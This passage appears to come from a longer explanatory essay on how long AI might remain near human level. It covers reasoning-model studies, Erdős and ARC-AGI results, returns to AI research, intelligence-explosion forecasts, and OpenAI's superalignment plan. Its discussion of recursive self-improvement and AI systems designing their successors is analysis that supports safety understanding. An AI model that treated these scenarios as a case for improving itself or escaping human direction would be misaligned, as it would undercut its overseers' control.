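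Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) studied when extra thinking can replace a larger model, in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*. On competition mathematics, a small model with extra time could outperform one about 14 times larger given the same total computing, if the small model already had some success on similar problems. On the hardest problems, extra time helped very little and the larger model did better. The small model also lost its advantage when it had many questions to answer, because long thought uses computing on every question while training uses it only once, as in Jones's experiments with Hex.

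### Whether training adds abilities or makes them quicker to reach

In 2025 researchers disagreed about what reasoning models gain from reinforcement learning, which is training that scores a model's attempts at problems and strengthens whatever led to success. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, compared trained models with the original models. The trained models solved more problems when each model had a single attempt, but the originals solved more when each had hundreds.

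An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the original model has a 2% chance of solving each of ten problems. Training raises that chance to 90% on six of them but lowers it to zero on the other four. With one attempt per problem, the original model solves 0.2 problems on average and the trained model solves 5.4. With 1,000 attempts, the original solves all ten and the trained model only six. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training made existing abilities easier to reach and added no new ones.

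Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) replied in *ProRL* that earlier experiments had stopped too soon. They trained a small model for much longer, on a wider range of tasks, and it then solved some problems that the original never solved however often it tried. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) objected in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that many of the original models' successes after many attempts were correct answers with faulty reasoning. Such answers are easy to get in hundreds of attempts when the answer is just a number. When the researchers counted only answers with sound reasoning, the trained models stayed ahead.

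The replies make it hard to defend a general claim that training adds nothing, but even if Yue and colleagues were right about most problems, their result would matter less than it seems. By the unlimited-time test, training that raises a model's chance of solving a problem from one in a million to one in a hundred only makes the model faster. But it also cuts the number of attempts needed by a factor of 10,000, which may turn a problem that is impractical to solve into one that takes an afternoon.

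### "The Illusion of Thinking"

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), a team at Apple, reported a limit to longer reasoning in *The Illusion of Thinking*. They tested reasoning models on puzzles that they could enlarge step by step, such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The models did well on medium-sized puzzles but failed completely beyond a certain size. As they neared that size, they also reasoned less, although they had tokens left, and giving them the method for solving the puzzle didn't help.

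*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which Alex Lawsen wrote with Claude and later described as a joke, made some serious objections. A tower of *n* disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 15 disks require at least 32,767, and a model may run out of room to list them. Models could write a program that prints the moves when asked for one. The Apple team also marked models as failing river-crossing puzzles that have no solution.

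In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the tests, and their results support parts of both earlier papers. The models solved very large river-crossing puzzles once the researchers removed the impossible ones. But they still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, even though the 255 moves required fit easily in a model's output.

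Performance can collapse suddenly even when a mind is able to reason. A player that makes each move correctly 99.9% of the time and never notices a mistake will complete a ten-disk tower, which takes 1,023 moves, about 36% of the time. With 15 disks, its chance is about six in a thousand trillion. Bostrom's imaginary poodles avoided this problem by voting on every step. Meyerson and colleagues did much the same with small language models in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). They gave the models the method, had several copies vote on each move, and completed a 20-disk tower, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. Extra computing solved a problem that longer reasoning alone had not, but only because people had divided it into steps small enough to vote on.

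### Sixty-eight open problems

Puzzles with known methods can't show whether a model finds ideas that people have missed. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom describe a fairer test, which the research group Epoch AI announced in September 2026. Paul Erdős was a Hungarian mathematician who posed hundreds of problems, and Thomas Bloom runs a website that collects them. Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the 652 problems still open, looking for the hardest and most interesting. Each had to be important enough that a human solution would deserve a paper in a leading journal.

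Every model got one attempt at each conjecture, with up to $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time, and no internet access or human help. It had to write its proof in Lean, a language in which a program can verify every step, so the test had the reliable checker that repeated attempts require. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest model, resolved 2 of the 68 conjectures. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none.

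More thinking doesn't explain the difference. Astra costs about twice as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol, so it resolved its two conjectures with fewer tokens than the older model used in its failed attempts. Bad luck is also an unlikely explanation, because if each of the other four models had a 50% chance of resolving each conjecture, the probability of all eight attempts failing would be 1 in 256. Those models might still have a small chance of success, since one failure per model is weak evidence of what a thousand attempts would produce.

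Adamczewski and Bloom also ran further attempts with Astra, often on larger budgets. The table covers the five conjectures Astra resolved and 56 others that it tried at least twice. Astra also failed to resolve the remaining seven in the original test.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
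| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | Unresolved | 0 of 172 | None |

The first of these dates from 1931 and is probably the oldest open problem Erdős posed. One of Astra's two disproofs took 27 hours and the other 84.

The whole effort cost over $220,000, about 11 times as much as the original test, and raised the number of conjectures solved from two to five. It helped most with conjectures that Astra could solve in some attempts but not others. Astra failed in all 172 attempts at the 56 unresolved conjectures in the table, which suggests that its average chance of success per attempt was below about 2%. If the chance was 1%, Astra would need about 70 attempts to have an even chance of solving one. If it was zero for most of them, more attempts wouldn't solve those. The budgets and software also varied between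 attempts, so these results can't establish how quickly returns diminish.

The requirement to use Lean may hide some ability. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an 18-page proof by an OpenAI model that took 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result the proof relied on. A model could have found a correct argument for one of Bloom's conjectures but run out of budget before it finished writing the argument in Lean.

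Other people soon solved more of them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a page that tracks the problems, listed 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October, many of them in a single OpenAI release of over 700 proofs. The 17 include solutions by anyone, with any budget, so they can't be compared with Astra's two. The mathematician Terence Tao has also pointed out that announced successes leave out the failures. Still, the 12 additional solutions show that some of the problems Astra failed to solve in September could be solved two months later.

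### Whether human text sets a ceiling

Language models learn from what people have written, which seems to limit them to the human level. A model that predicted human text perfectly would write as people do, including their mistakes. It might be very fast and draw on more facts than any one person knows, but nothing in its training would lead it to write something no person would think of. That limit would be the kind of cause Yudkowsky's bottleneck needs.

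One of several problems with this argument is that predicting a text can be harder than writing it, as Yudkowsky argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). A person can multiply two large primes and write down the product followed by the primes, but a model given the product first has to factorise it to predict what comes next. So the training task has no ceiling at the human level, though a model may fail at the hard parts.

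A model that copies many people can also outperform all of them. Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained a model on chess games between players rated no higher than 1000, and it played at about 1500. Different players make different mistakes, so a model that always picks the most likely move avoids many of them. This didn't work when the players in the training games were rated up to 1500, perhaps because their mistakes were less varied. Averaging also can't supply a good move that none of the players would consider.

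Training by trial and reward goes further than imitation because it can reward a correct answer that no person would have written. A Lean proof, for example, passes or fails regardless of who thought of it. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, say that imitation of human data is approaching its limits in fields such as mathematics. They expect models to pass those limits by learning from the results of their own actions, as AlphaZero did.

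The formula for repeated attempts also limits this kind of training, because a model that never solves a problem gets no reward and learns nothing from it. If developers allow 1,000 attempts per problem, a model with a one-in-a-million chance of success on each attempt will almost never succeed. But practice on easier problems may raise that chance to one in a thousand, and then the model can start learning from the harder problem too. This process resembles Yudkowsky's ladder, on which each rung lengthens the climber's arms. This training works only where a checker can tell good answers from bad.

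Mathematics has such a checker, and results there changed quickly in 2026. In January, Tao estimated that the tools then available could solve only 1 or 2% of the open Erdős problems with minimal human help, according to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem*. He thought these were mostly easy problems that nobody had seriously tried, and was more impressed by the speed of the work. Three months earlier, an OpenAI executive had claimed ten new solutions, but the model had only found existing ones in the literature (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

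By spring the models were finding things that specialists had missed. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem* reports a solution that took about 80 minutes and, in Tao's view, revealed a connection between two fields that nobody had described. In May an OpenAI model disproved a famous 1946 conjecture about distances between points, using a branch of mathematics that, according to Quanta Magazine, no one had successfully applied to the problem. Both models recombined what people already knew, which a defender of the ceiling could point out, but people do most of their mathematics in the same way.

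The most famous result came on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. It concerns how prime numbers are distributed, and mathematicians had been trying to prove it since 1859. Alpöge published about 17 million lines of Lean. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran four checks on them and found no errors. The groups that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof within a day, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), though the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to award its $1 million prize.

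Alpöge and Claude worked on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis together. Alpöge chose the approach, which builds on a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. He credits Claude with crucial steps and says that near the end it "far outpaced me", as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports. The mathematician Kit Yates thinks people will remember the proof as the moment when AI overtook humans in arguably the hardest mental work there is. His *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) compares it with AlphaGo's most famous move.

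It is harder to say whether the proof required more cleverness than people have or only more speed. Human mathematicians might have found it given another few thousand years. Reading it at one line per second, without sleep, would take more than six months. The Fields medalist James Maynard said that no human yet fully understood it. Rubinstein wrote a 265-page guide within two days with the help of three AI systems, but the guide leaves 13 steps unproved. If mathematicians eventually follow the whole argument, that will fit Egan's view that patience and a large notebook are enough.

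ARC-AGI-3 tests the ceiling differently, using small interactive games without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them, and no written solutions existed for models to copy. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that the best model scored 0.5% when the test came out in March. In September, its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7% for Astra with the foundation's standard software. These scores show that learning from human text had not left models permanently unable to handle unfamiliar rules. They can't show that a model is cleverer than people, because people can already solve every game.

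Training on human text doesn't limit a language model to human ability on tasks where a program can check the answer. Much less is known about work such as choosing a good research question or running a company, where the results take years to judge or the people judging them may not recognise an answer better than their own.

### Human level at which task

The same Astra model also scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 on the same day, with software that used OpenAI's own methods for managing what the model keeps in view. Whether it performed below the human level or at it depended on that software.

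Mathematicians who use these models describe a similar mixture. In The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, the number theorist Abhishek Saha compares them to "a solid and indefatigable PhD student", and Timothy Gowers, who won a Fields Medal, says that twice, a model's first attempt solved a problem he had spent considerable time on. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that their trial measures only problem-solving, while much of a mathematician's skill lies in finding the right question. During the Bun port, copies of a model that could together draft up to 1,300 lines of code a minute kept undoing one another's work until Sumner banned the commands responsible.

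"Human level" describes people reasonably well, because a person who is excellent at algebra is usually at least competent at remembering what a colleague is doing. But a language model can be far above Gowers at one task and below a new employee at another. A single score that averages the two hides this difference and depends mostly on which tasks somebody chose to include.

How long a human-level stage could last depends partly on when we say it begins. If matching us at one mental task is enough, it began with arithmetic many decades ago. But by the time machines match us at every task, they will already be far ahead at most of them, so a stage that begins only then may last no time at all. An emulation would avoid this problem because it would copy a person's weaknesses along with their strengths.

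## AI systems that do AI research

AI systems now help write the learning methods of later AI systems, whereas AlphaZero could not improve its own. Fast minds of ordinary intelligence might likewise use their extra time to build something cleverer.

### How a fast mind might build a cleverer one

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) distinguishes three levels of machine intelligence. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" is more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He argues that each level will lead to the next. He stipulates that extra speed alone doesn't count as extra intelligence, so a mind of ordinary human intelligence counts only as AI, however fast it runs.

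The step from AI+ to AI++ is Good's intelligence explosion. It depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation designs a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, the fiftieth successor is about 117 times as intelligent as the first designer.

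Chalmers lists several ways the thesis could fail. Intelligence may have an upper limit, or more intelligent systems may not be better designers. Returns may also diminish, so that a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain, then 2.5%, and so on. In that case the total gain never exceeds about 21%, however many generations follow. Fast minds would get through those generations sooner than we would, and then remain slightly more intelligent than people.

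But the thesis describes what happens once something cleverer than people exists. Minds that are only fast have to create it first, and for that step Chalmers relies on his expectation that whatever method produces human-level AI will be "extendible", meaning easy to improve. Programmers can improve almost any program and run almost any training process for longer. Human reproduction also creates human-level minds, but getting better at conceiving children doesn't make the children cleverer. Brain emulation isn't extendible either, since a more accurate copy of a brain is no cleverer than the brain. Chalmers still thinks emulations would help, because fast ones could find an extendible method sooner than we could.

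Bostrom's claim that each form of superintelligence could eventually create the others supports the same step. A speed superintelligence can do anything that human researchers can do, so if people could ever design a cleverer mind, it could do so much sooner. Bostrom recognises that humans could also eventually create every form, provided that we can create one. The claim therefore depends on the assumption that minds like ours can find the design, and it includes no estimate of how much research that takes.

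*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) places the start of runaway improvement at the point where each gain in research ability outweighs the growing difficulty of further progress. That point need not be at human level or any other particular level of intelligence, so a fast mind of human intelligence could be on either side of it. Chalmers likewise allows that a system well below human level might set off the process.

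### Returns to research

Yudkowsky's 1998 model had a similar boundary, but he had no data to locate it. Economists now try to estimate it from the history of software. Their key quantity is the returns to research, or *r*, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Efficiency here means how much developers get out of a given amount of computing power.

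Suppose AI systems do all AI research on a fixed stock of computers. The field has already had 1,000 years of research, and the AI systems do another 1,000 in the first calendar year. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many researchers.

If *r* is 2, that first doubling of total effort makes software four times as efficient. The workforce then does 4,000 years of research per calendar year, so the next doubling, which requires another 2,000 years of research, takes six months. If *r* is ½, the first doubling makes software only 1.4 times as efficient, and the next 2,000 years of research take 17 months.

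| Doubling of total research effort | Time if *r* = ½ | Time if *r* = 1 | Time if *r* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 17 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| Third | 24 months | 12 months | 3 months |
| Fourth | 34 months | 12 months | 6 weeks |
| Efficiency after all four | 4 times | 16 times | 256 times |

(To keep the sums simple, the workforce grows only at the end of each row.)

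Progress accelerates when *r* is above 1 and slows when it is below 1, but it doesn't stop even in the slow column. Poor returns would delay a cleverer successor but not rule one out, and a complete bottleneck would require *r* to be close to zero. The delay could still be very long for the minds doing the research. At 1,000 times human speed, they would experience the 34 months in the fourth row as about 2,800 years.

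*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses estimates that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill published with Epoch AI. Values above 1 would mean acceleration, and the central estimates for three areas of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. But the uncertainty is large, and in two of the three areas the 90% interval includes values below 1.

From the averages, Chan and colleagues calculate that after full automation, each doubling of software efficiency would take 76% as long as the one before. Efficiency currently doubles about every 4.5 months, so after about nine doublings, or 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as it is today. This assumes that *r* stays constant and that nothing else slows progress. Forethought, a research group, also concluded in an earlier study, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence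 Explosion?*, that software is probably improving fast enough to overcome diminishing returns.

The estimates may be too high because they come from years when developers were also buying far more computers, and some software improvements work well only in very large models. If computing power had stayed fixed, the same research might have achieved less.

Toby Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that many of these models measure the cost of running AI systems that do research. He calls the result a "labour explosion", because the number of these systems could grow enormously without any of them becoming more intelligent. This is Hutter's speed explosion, except that the number of systems grows instead of their speed. Ord treats such models as a lower bound, because the systems could also work on becoming more intelligent.

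Existing estimates of *r* give some support for that, because they measure how much computing it takes to train a system to a given level of ability. When that amount falls, developers can use the same computing to train a more capable system instead of using less to train an equally capable one. Nobody knows how to convert such gains into a number of researchers, though. Chan and colleagues assume the two are proportional, but acknowledge that even a huge number of mediocre researchers may not replace one genius.

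### Too few computers for the experiments

AI researchers test most ideas by training models, so they need computers as well as time to think. Epoch AI estimated that in 2024 only about 10% of OpenAI's research computing went into final training runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists a shortage of computing for experiments among the main reasons research by AI might not accelerate.

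AI research labour would be plentiful. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In one set of tests, AI agents produced about 500,000 tokens on tasks that would take a human expert up to a working day. At that rate, 10 trillion tokens would match a day's work by about 20 million researchers, compared with the few thousand that leading AI companies employ. This assumes that expert-level systems need no more computing power to run than today's.

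How much those 20 million could achieve depends on the size of the experiments they need. If tests on small models predict what will work in large ones, a bigger workforce can plan the tests better and learn more from the same computers. But if only tests on models nearly as large as the newest ones are informative, the number of useful tests is roughly fixed. More efficient software doesn't raise that number, because it reduces by the same proportion the computing needed to train the models they are trying to beat.

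In 2025, Whitfill and the economist Cheryl Wu tried to determine whether AI research could accelerate through software improvements alone. Their data suggested that it could not if experiments must grow in step with the largest models. Nobody has shown that experiments must grow this way, and Cunningham and colleagues describe the findings as inconclusive. Forethought accepts that limited computing would slow progress but still considers an intelligence explosion plausible.

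People who expect an explosion also point out that the computing available for AI research has grown more than 10-million-fold since 2012, and that research has kept working across that whole range. One reader replied, in the comments on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D*, that the largest models grew too, so the number of experiments near their size did not rise nearly as much as total computing. We therefore can't tell from history what would happen if the number of researchers multiplied but computing stayed the same.

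### The slow corporation

That comment responds to a thought experiment by Ryan Greenblatt and Eli Lifland (2025), in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*. They imagine companies that get the same total amount of computing, 10 million chip-years on Nvidia's H100 chips, but very different amounts of time to think.

| Company | Time its staff have to work | Chips running during that time |
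|---|---|---|
| Slow | 1 week | 500 million |
| Normal | 1 year | 10 million |
| Automated | 50 years | 200,000 |

The automated company's staff are AI systems that live through 50 years in one calendar year. The slow company also has fewer researchers than the normal one, and the automated company has many more.

Most people expect the slow company to achieve much less than the normal one. Its staff would have only a week to think of experiments for 500 million chips, and would waste most of the chips. If having less time to think does so much damage, having more should help a lot, so the automated company should be well ahead of the normal one. Anyone who believes computing is the only real limit has to accept that the slow company would do nearly as well as the others.

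The argument works against the claim that computing alone matters, but the slow company's failure exaggerates what the automated company would gain. Part of the slow company's trouble has nothing to do with thinking. Nobody can finish a three-month training run in a week just by adding chips, because data still has to move between them. Researchers used to today's mix of staff and computers would also struggle with a very different one. Neither problem turns into an advantage when the staff speed up.

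If a company's staff ran at 1,000 times human speed, they would do 1,000 years of work each calendar year. Spread over that work, the company's 10 million chips would provide only as much computing as 10,000 chips provide to staff working at human speed. At a million times human speed, the equivalent would be ten chips. Researchers with a million years and ten chips might discover a great deal of mathematics, but they would probably learn much less about how large models behave. Extra speed is most useful when researchers have plenty of computing for each year of work, so further increases become less useful as the staff get faster.

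### Harder ideas and harder minds

The philosopher David Thorstad has made the fullest case against the whole argument, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. The paper disputes the claim that machines' general intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate through recursive self-improvement until it causes a break in human history. He objects that good ideas become harder to find and that a process tends to slow to the pace of its slowest part. He also argues that huge increases in computing power have brought only modest improvements in what computers do.

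Computer chips are a standard example of ideas getting harder to find. Doubling the number of components on a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, which is a serious problem for an industry that has to hire people. But chips improved more than a million-fold over the same period. If the researchers had been programs running on those chips, their numbers could also have grown a million-fold, far more than the 18-fold increase needed. An estimate of *r* makes the same comparison, so a value above 1 already accounts for ideas getting harder to find.

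Thorstad's point about modest improvements depends partly on the scale used to measure them, as chess ratings showed. His point that a process is limited by its slowest part is harder to answer, and is essentially the same as the dispute about experiments.

Ramez Naam, a computer scientist and novelist, argued in *The Singularity Is Further Than It Appears* (2014) that minds may get harder to design as they get more intelligent. He calculated that if the difficulty grows with the square of the intelligence wanted, an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design a mind only about 70% as intelligent as itself. This is because the square root of 2 is about 70% of 2.

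Naam's figure is inconsistent with his own example. By the same rule, a team with an intelligence of 1 could build only a mind of 1, but in the example it builds a mind of 2. If we adjust the rule to fit the example, the AI can build a mind of 2.8 in the time the team took. Its successors reach 3.4 and then 3.7, but never pass 4. The process still stalls, as Naam expected, though well above the level of the first AI. Giving each generation more time to think would raise the ceiling, and fast minds have that extra time.

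In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the essayist Gwern Branwen replied to arguments of this kind by pointing out that the computation needed grows most steeply for exact solutions of the worst cases, whereas people and programs usually manage with approximations. He added that an AI could obtain more computers, and that even a small advantage over people might have large consequences. The last point is about power rather than intelligence, since an AI could defeat its rivals without getting any cleverer. The first is a good answer to anyone who treats a steep difficulty curve as proof of a limit, but it doesn't show that the curve for minds is shallow. Only measurements of real research could show that.

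### What AI researchers could do by late 2026

Most figures on how much AI contributes to research at the leading companies come from the companies themselves. Anthropic reports that AI systems wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026. It also reports that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from about 1% in March, meaning that Claude carries out this work with only high-level supervision from people. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings.

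Anthropic nevertheless found no sustained doubling in its pace of progress. The two findings are consistent, because if the 26% took no time and nothing else changed, the whole job would finish only about 1.35 times faster.

OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defined as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still set the priorities. This claim is also self-reported, and a system that fits the definition could work very fast without being able to decide what research is worth doing.

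Outside researchers have tested that kind of judgement directly. In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. According to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*, each agent had six days, $3,000 for its own running costs, extra computing for experiments, and open access to the web. The original authors then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

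The agents read the literature, set up the computers, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote two complete papers without help. Reviewers rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, criticising weak experimental designs and conclusions that the results didn't support. The agents also kept following unpromising ideas after their own review tools had flagged many of the problems.

More speed or money would probably not have fixed these papers. Both agents spent less than half their budgets, and one declared its project finished seven hours before the deadline. They had the chance to reconsider but didn't use it well, like the people who gave up early on hard reasoning tests. Two papers are a very small sample, though, and the reviewers already had their own answers to the questions, which may have made them less open to a different approach.

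Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked AI agents to invent a training technique that would improve performance as much as one from a recent paper the models had never seen. In the published technique, an AI system learns from its own earlier mistakes. The agents' best attempts achieved 15% of the improvement, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. These are early results on a single technique, and the researchers who invented it might also have done poorly if asked to match a particular discovery on demand.

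Some AI researchers had predicted this pattern. In interviews for *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024), they said they expected engineering to be easier to automate than coming up with ideas. The pattern has exceptions in both directions. Chan and colleagues mention AI systems that found better solutions than human experts to a problem in AI safety, and an automated system whose paper passed peer review at a conference workshop. They also note that GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete.

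*Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, October 2026) found that no publicly disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its successors. The UK's AI Security Institute gave a similar account in its *Technical primer* on 30 November. AI systems propose and test their own ideas in some projects, but people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

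*2027*, a post on a personal blog, reports that OpenAI recently classified a newer model, Astra 6.2, as "High" in its ability to improve AI. The blog is a weak source. The label may also mean less than it seems to, because under the rules OpenAI published in 2025, a model reached that level if it helped each researcher about as much as a good mid-career engineer would.

### Whether the loop can sustain itself yet

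Cunningham and colleagues estimate how close the process is to sustaining itself. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. A gain of one point requires software to become roughly 15% more efficient. Over the years they studied, efficiency and research effort both grew about threefold a year, so 15% more efficiency takes about 15% more effort. Each point must therefore make research about 15% more productive to make up for the extra effort the next point takes.

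Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is from February 2025. Early studies found no clear benefit from AI for engineers, but by 2026 Anthropic's engineers reported that it made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. A gain of 15% per point would have made them more than nine times as productive.

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration without more people or computers, though it seems to be getting stronger. They call the calculation rough and consider the fourfold figure very likely too high. That figure was self-reported by people using another model, Mythos Preview. But the 15% threshold depends on their estimate that the returns to research are about 1. With returns of 1.4, close to the average that Chan and colleagues use, the threshold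 would fall to about 11%, although the two groups measure research effort differently. A small change in either number could reverse the conclusion.

Even a loop that crosses the threshold might stall soon afterwards. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of running a model, and AI researchers can improve only one of them. Making that process a thousand times cheaper would only about halve the total cost, and further work on it would save almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts" because AI is better at some kinds of research than others.

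They also distinguish narrow abilities from broad ones. Agents might become excellent at making software run faster, where a program can measure the result, but remain ordinary at running a company or judging a scientific theory. Better software would help them improve software further without improving their judgment much. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* raises the related possibility that automated research speeds up familiar kinds of progress without fundamentally changing AI.

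Systems like these would have enormous speed, great skill at calculation and human-level judgement, so they would be closer to Yudkowsky's mildly transhuman beings than the superintelligences in most forecasts are. Cunningham and colleagues allow that narrow research could end this stage by producing a much better way to learn from few examples, after which the other abilities might follow quickly.

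### How long the stage might last

Forecasts of the time from human-level AI research to superintelligence are estimates of how long the intermediate stage would last. They use different starting points and different definitions of the end.

Chalmers allows decades for the step from human-level AI to AI+ and decades more for the step to AI++, but he calls these figures conservative and thinks it would not be unreasonable to suggest years. Forethought expects that the first systems able to automate all AI development could produce dramatically more advanced ones within months. In a 2025 follow-up study, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought gave about a 60% chance that such an intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. *AI 2027*, a scenario published the same year, puts about four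 months between a superhuman AI researcher and superintelligence.

| Forecast | Length of the period | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Chalmers, human-level AI to AI++ | Decades, perhaps years | The method is extendible and gains in intelligence carry over to design |
| Forethought, full automation to dramatically more advanced AI | Months | Computing stays fixed and returns to research stay above 1 |
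| Chan and colleagues, full automation to a tenfold pace | About 17 months | Returns stay at about 1.4 and nothing else slows research |
| *AI 2027*, superhuman researcher to superintelligence | About 4 months | Each more capable system multiplies the pace of research |

These figures aren't directly comparable. The 17 months end with fast progress, and nobody knows how much progress separates a human-level researcher from a superintelligence. If closing that gap would take ten years at today's pace, a tenfold speedup would still leave up to another year of work.

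Ord identifies a lower limit that many of the models leave out. Each generation of AI has to exist before it can help to build the next, so the stage lasts at least as long as

number of generations × time per generation

The largest training runs can take three months or more. If each generation of AI needs a run that long, the stage lasts at least a year if superintelligence is four generations away, and at least five years if it is twenty away. Progress could still be extremely fast, because each generation might improve on the last by a larger factor. But the series of shrinking doublings that reaches infinite speed in four years is possible only if the time per generation shrinks towards zero. Developers may avoid some of the wait by improving a finished model instead of training a new one, and more efficient training would shorten the runs, but it is unclear how much time either method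 can save.

People also disagree about whether the acceleration will come soon. In a 2025 survey by the research organisation METR, experts gave a median 20% chance that the growth of effective computing (computing power adjusted for better software) would become three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records at prediction, gave 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028.

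Most of the specific forecasts range from a few months to a few years of calendar time. A mind running at 1,000 times human speed would do over 300 years of thinking in the four months in *AI 2027*, and about 1,400 years in Chan and colleagues' 17 months. It might spend most of that time waiting for training runs to finish.

All of these estimates assume that somebody keeps trying to build more intelligent systems. Chalmers sets aside disasters, "disinclination" and "active prevention", which could stop intelligent systems from using their ability to build better ones. If researchers, human or artificial, chose not to build better systems, none of these estimates would show how long the stage could last.

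## Plans to hold AI at human level

Two entries in Yudkowsky's 1998 list describe people delaying superintelligence on purpose. In "Synchronization", all of humanity upgrades itself in step, and nobody can create a self-improving AI for at least a thousand years of subjective time. Yudkowsky saw no natural reason for such a delay and gave the scenario a slight chance only because people might arrange it deliberately.

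The cheating he expected would be easier than it sounds, because the thousand years are subjective. Someone who secretly ran at 1,000 times the agreed speed would live through them in one calendar year, without being any more intelligent than the others. An agreement to advance together would therefore have to limit speed as well as intelligence.

In "The Pause", the group that leads in nanotechnology confiscates everyone else's advanced technology and declares "a Utopian holiday for the next millennium", during which nobody ages or becomes superintelligent. Yudkowsky called the group's members "Aristoi", after a novel by Walter Jon Williams, and thought they might also enhance everyone's brain slowly and at the same rate. He thought this world would at first be slightly less vulnerable to cheating, presumably because the cheaters would have lost their tools. But he doubted that nanotechnology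 would be easy enough to program to give anyone so much power.

Nobody has tried either plan. AI companies have had a more modest idea, which is to use the human-level stage while it lasts.

### OpenAI's human-level researcher

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a programme to work out how to align a superintelligence, or make it do what people intend. Developers relied on people to judge whether an AI was behaving well, but people can't reliably judge a system much cleverer than themselves. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) proposed building a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", running it on vast amounts of computing power, and using it to align more capable systems step by step.

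The company gave the job to its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike. It set a goal of finishing within four years and promised them 20% of the computing power it had already secured. To align the first automated researcher, the team would use AI to help people evaluate other AI, search automatically for bad behaviour, and deliberately train some misaligned models to see whether its tests detected them.

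The plan would fail if AI passed through the human level too quickly. OpenAI didn't estimate how long AI would stay at that level or propose to hold it there. A short stage might suffice if the automated researchers ran fast enough. But a company could just as easily use the same researchers to make AI more capable, and its competitors would have good reason to do so.

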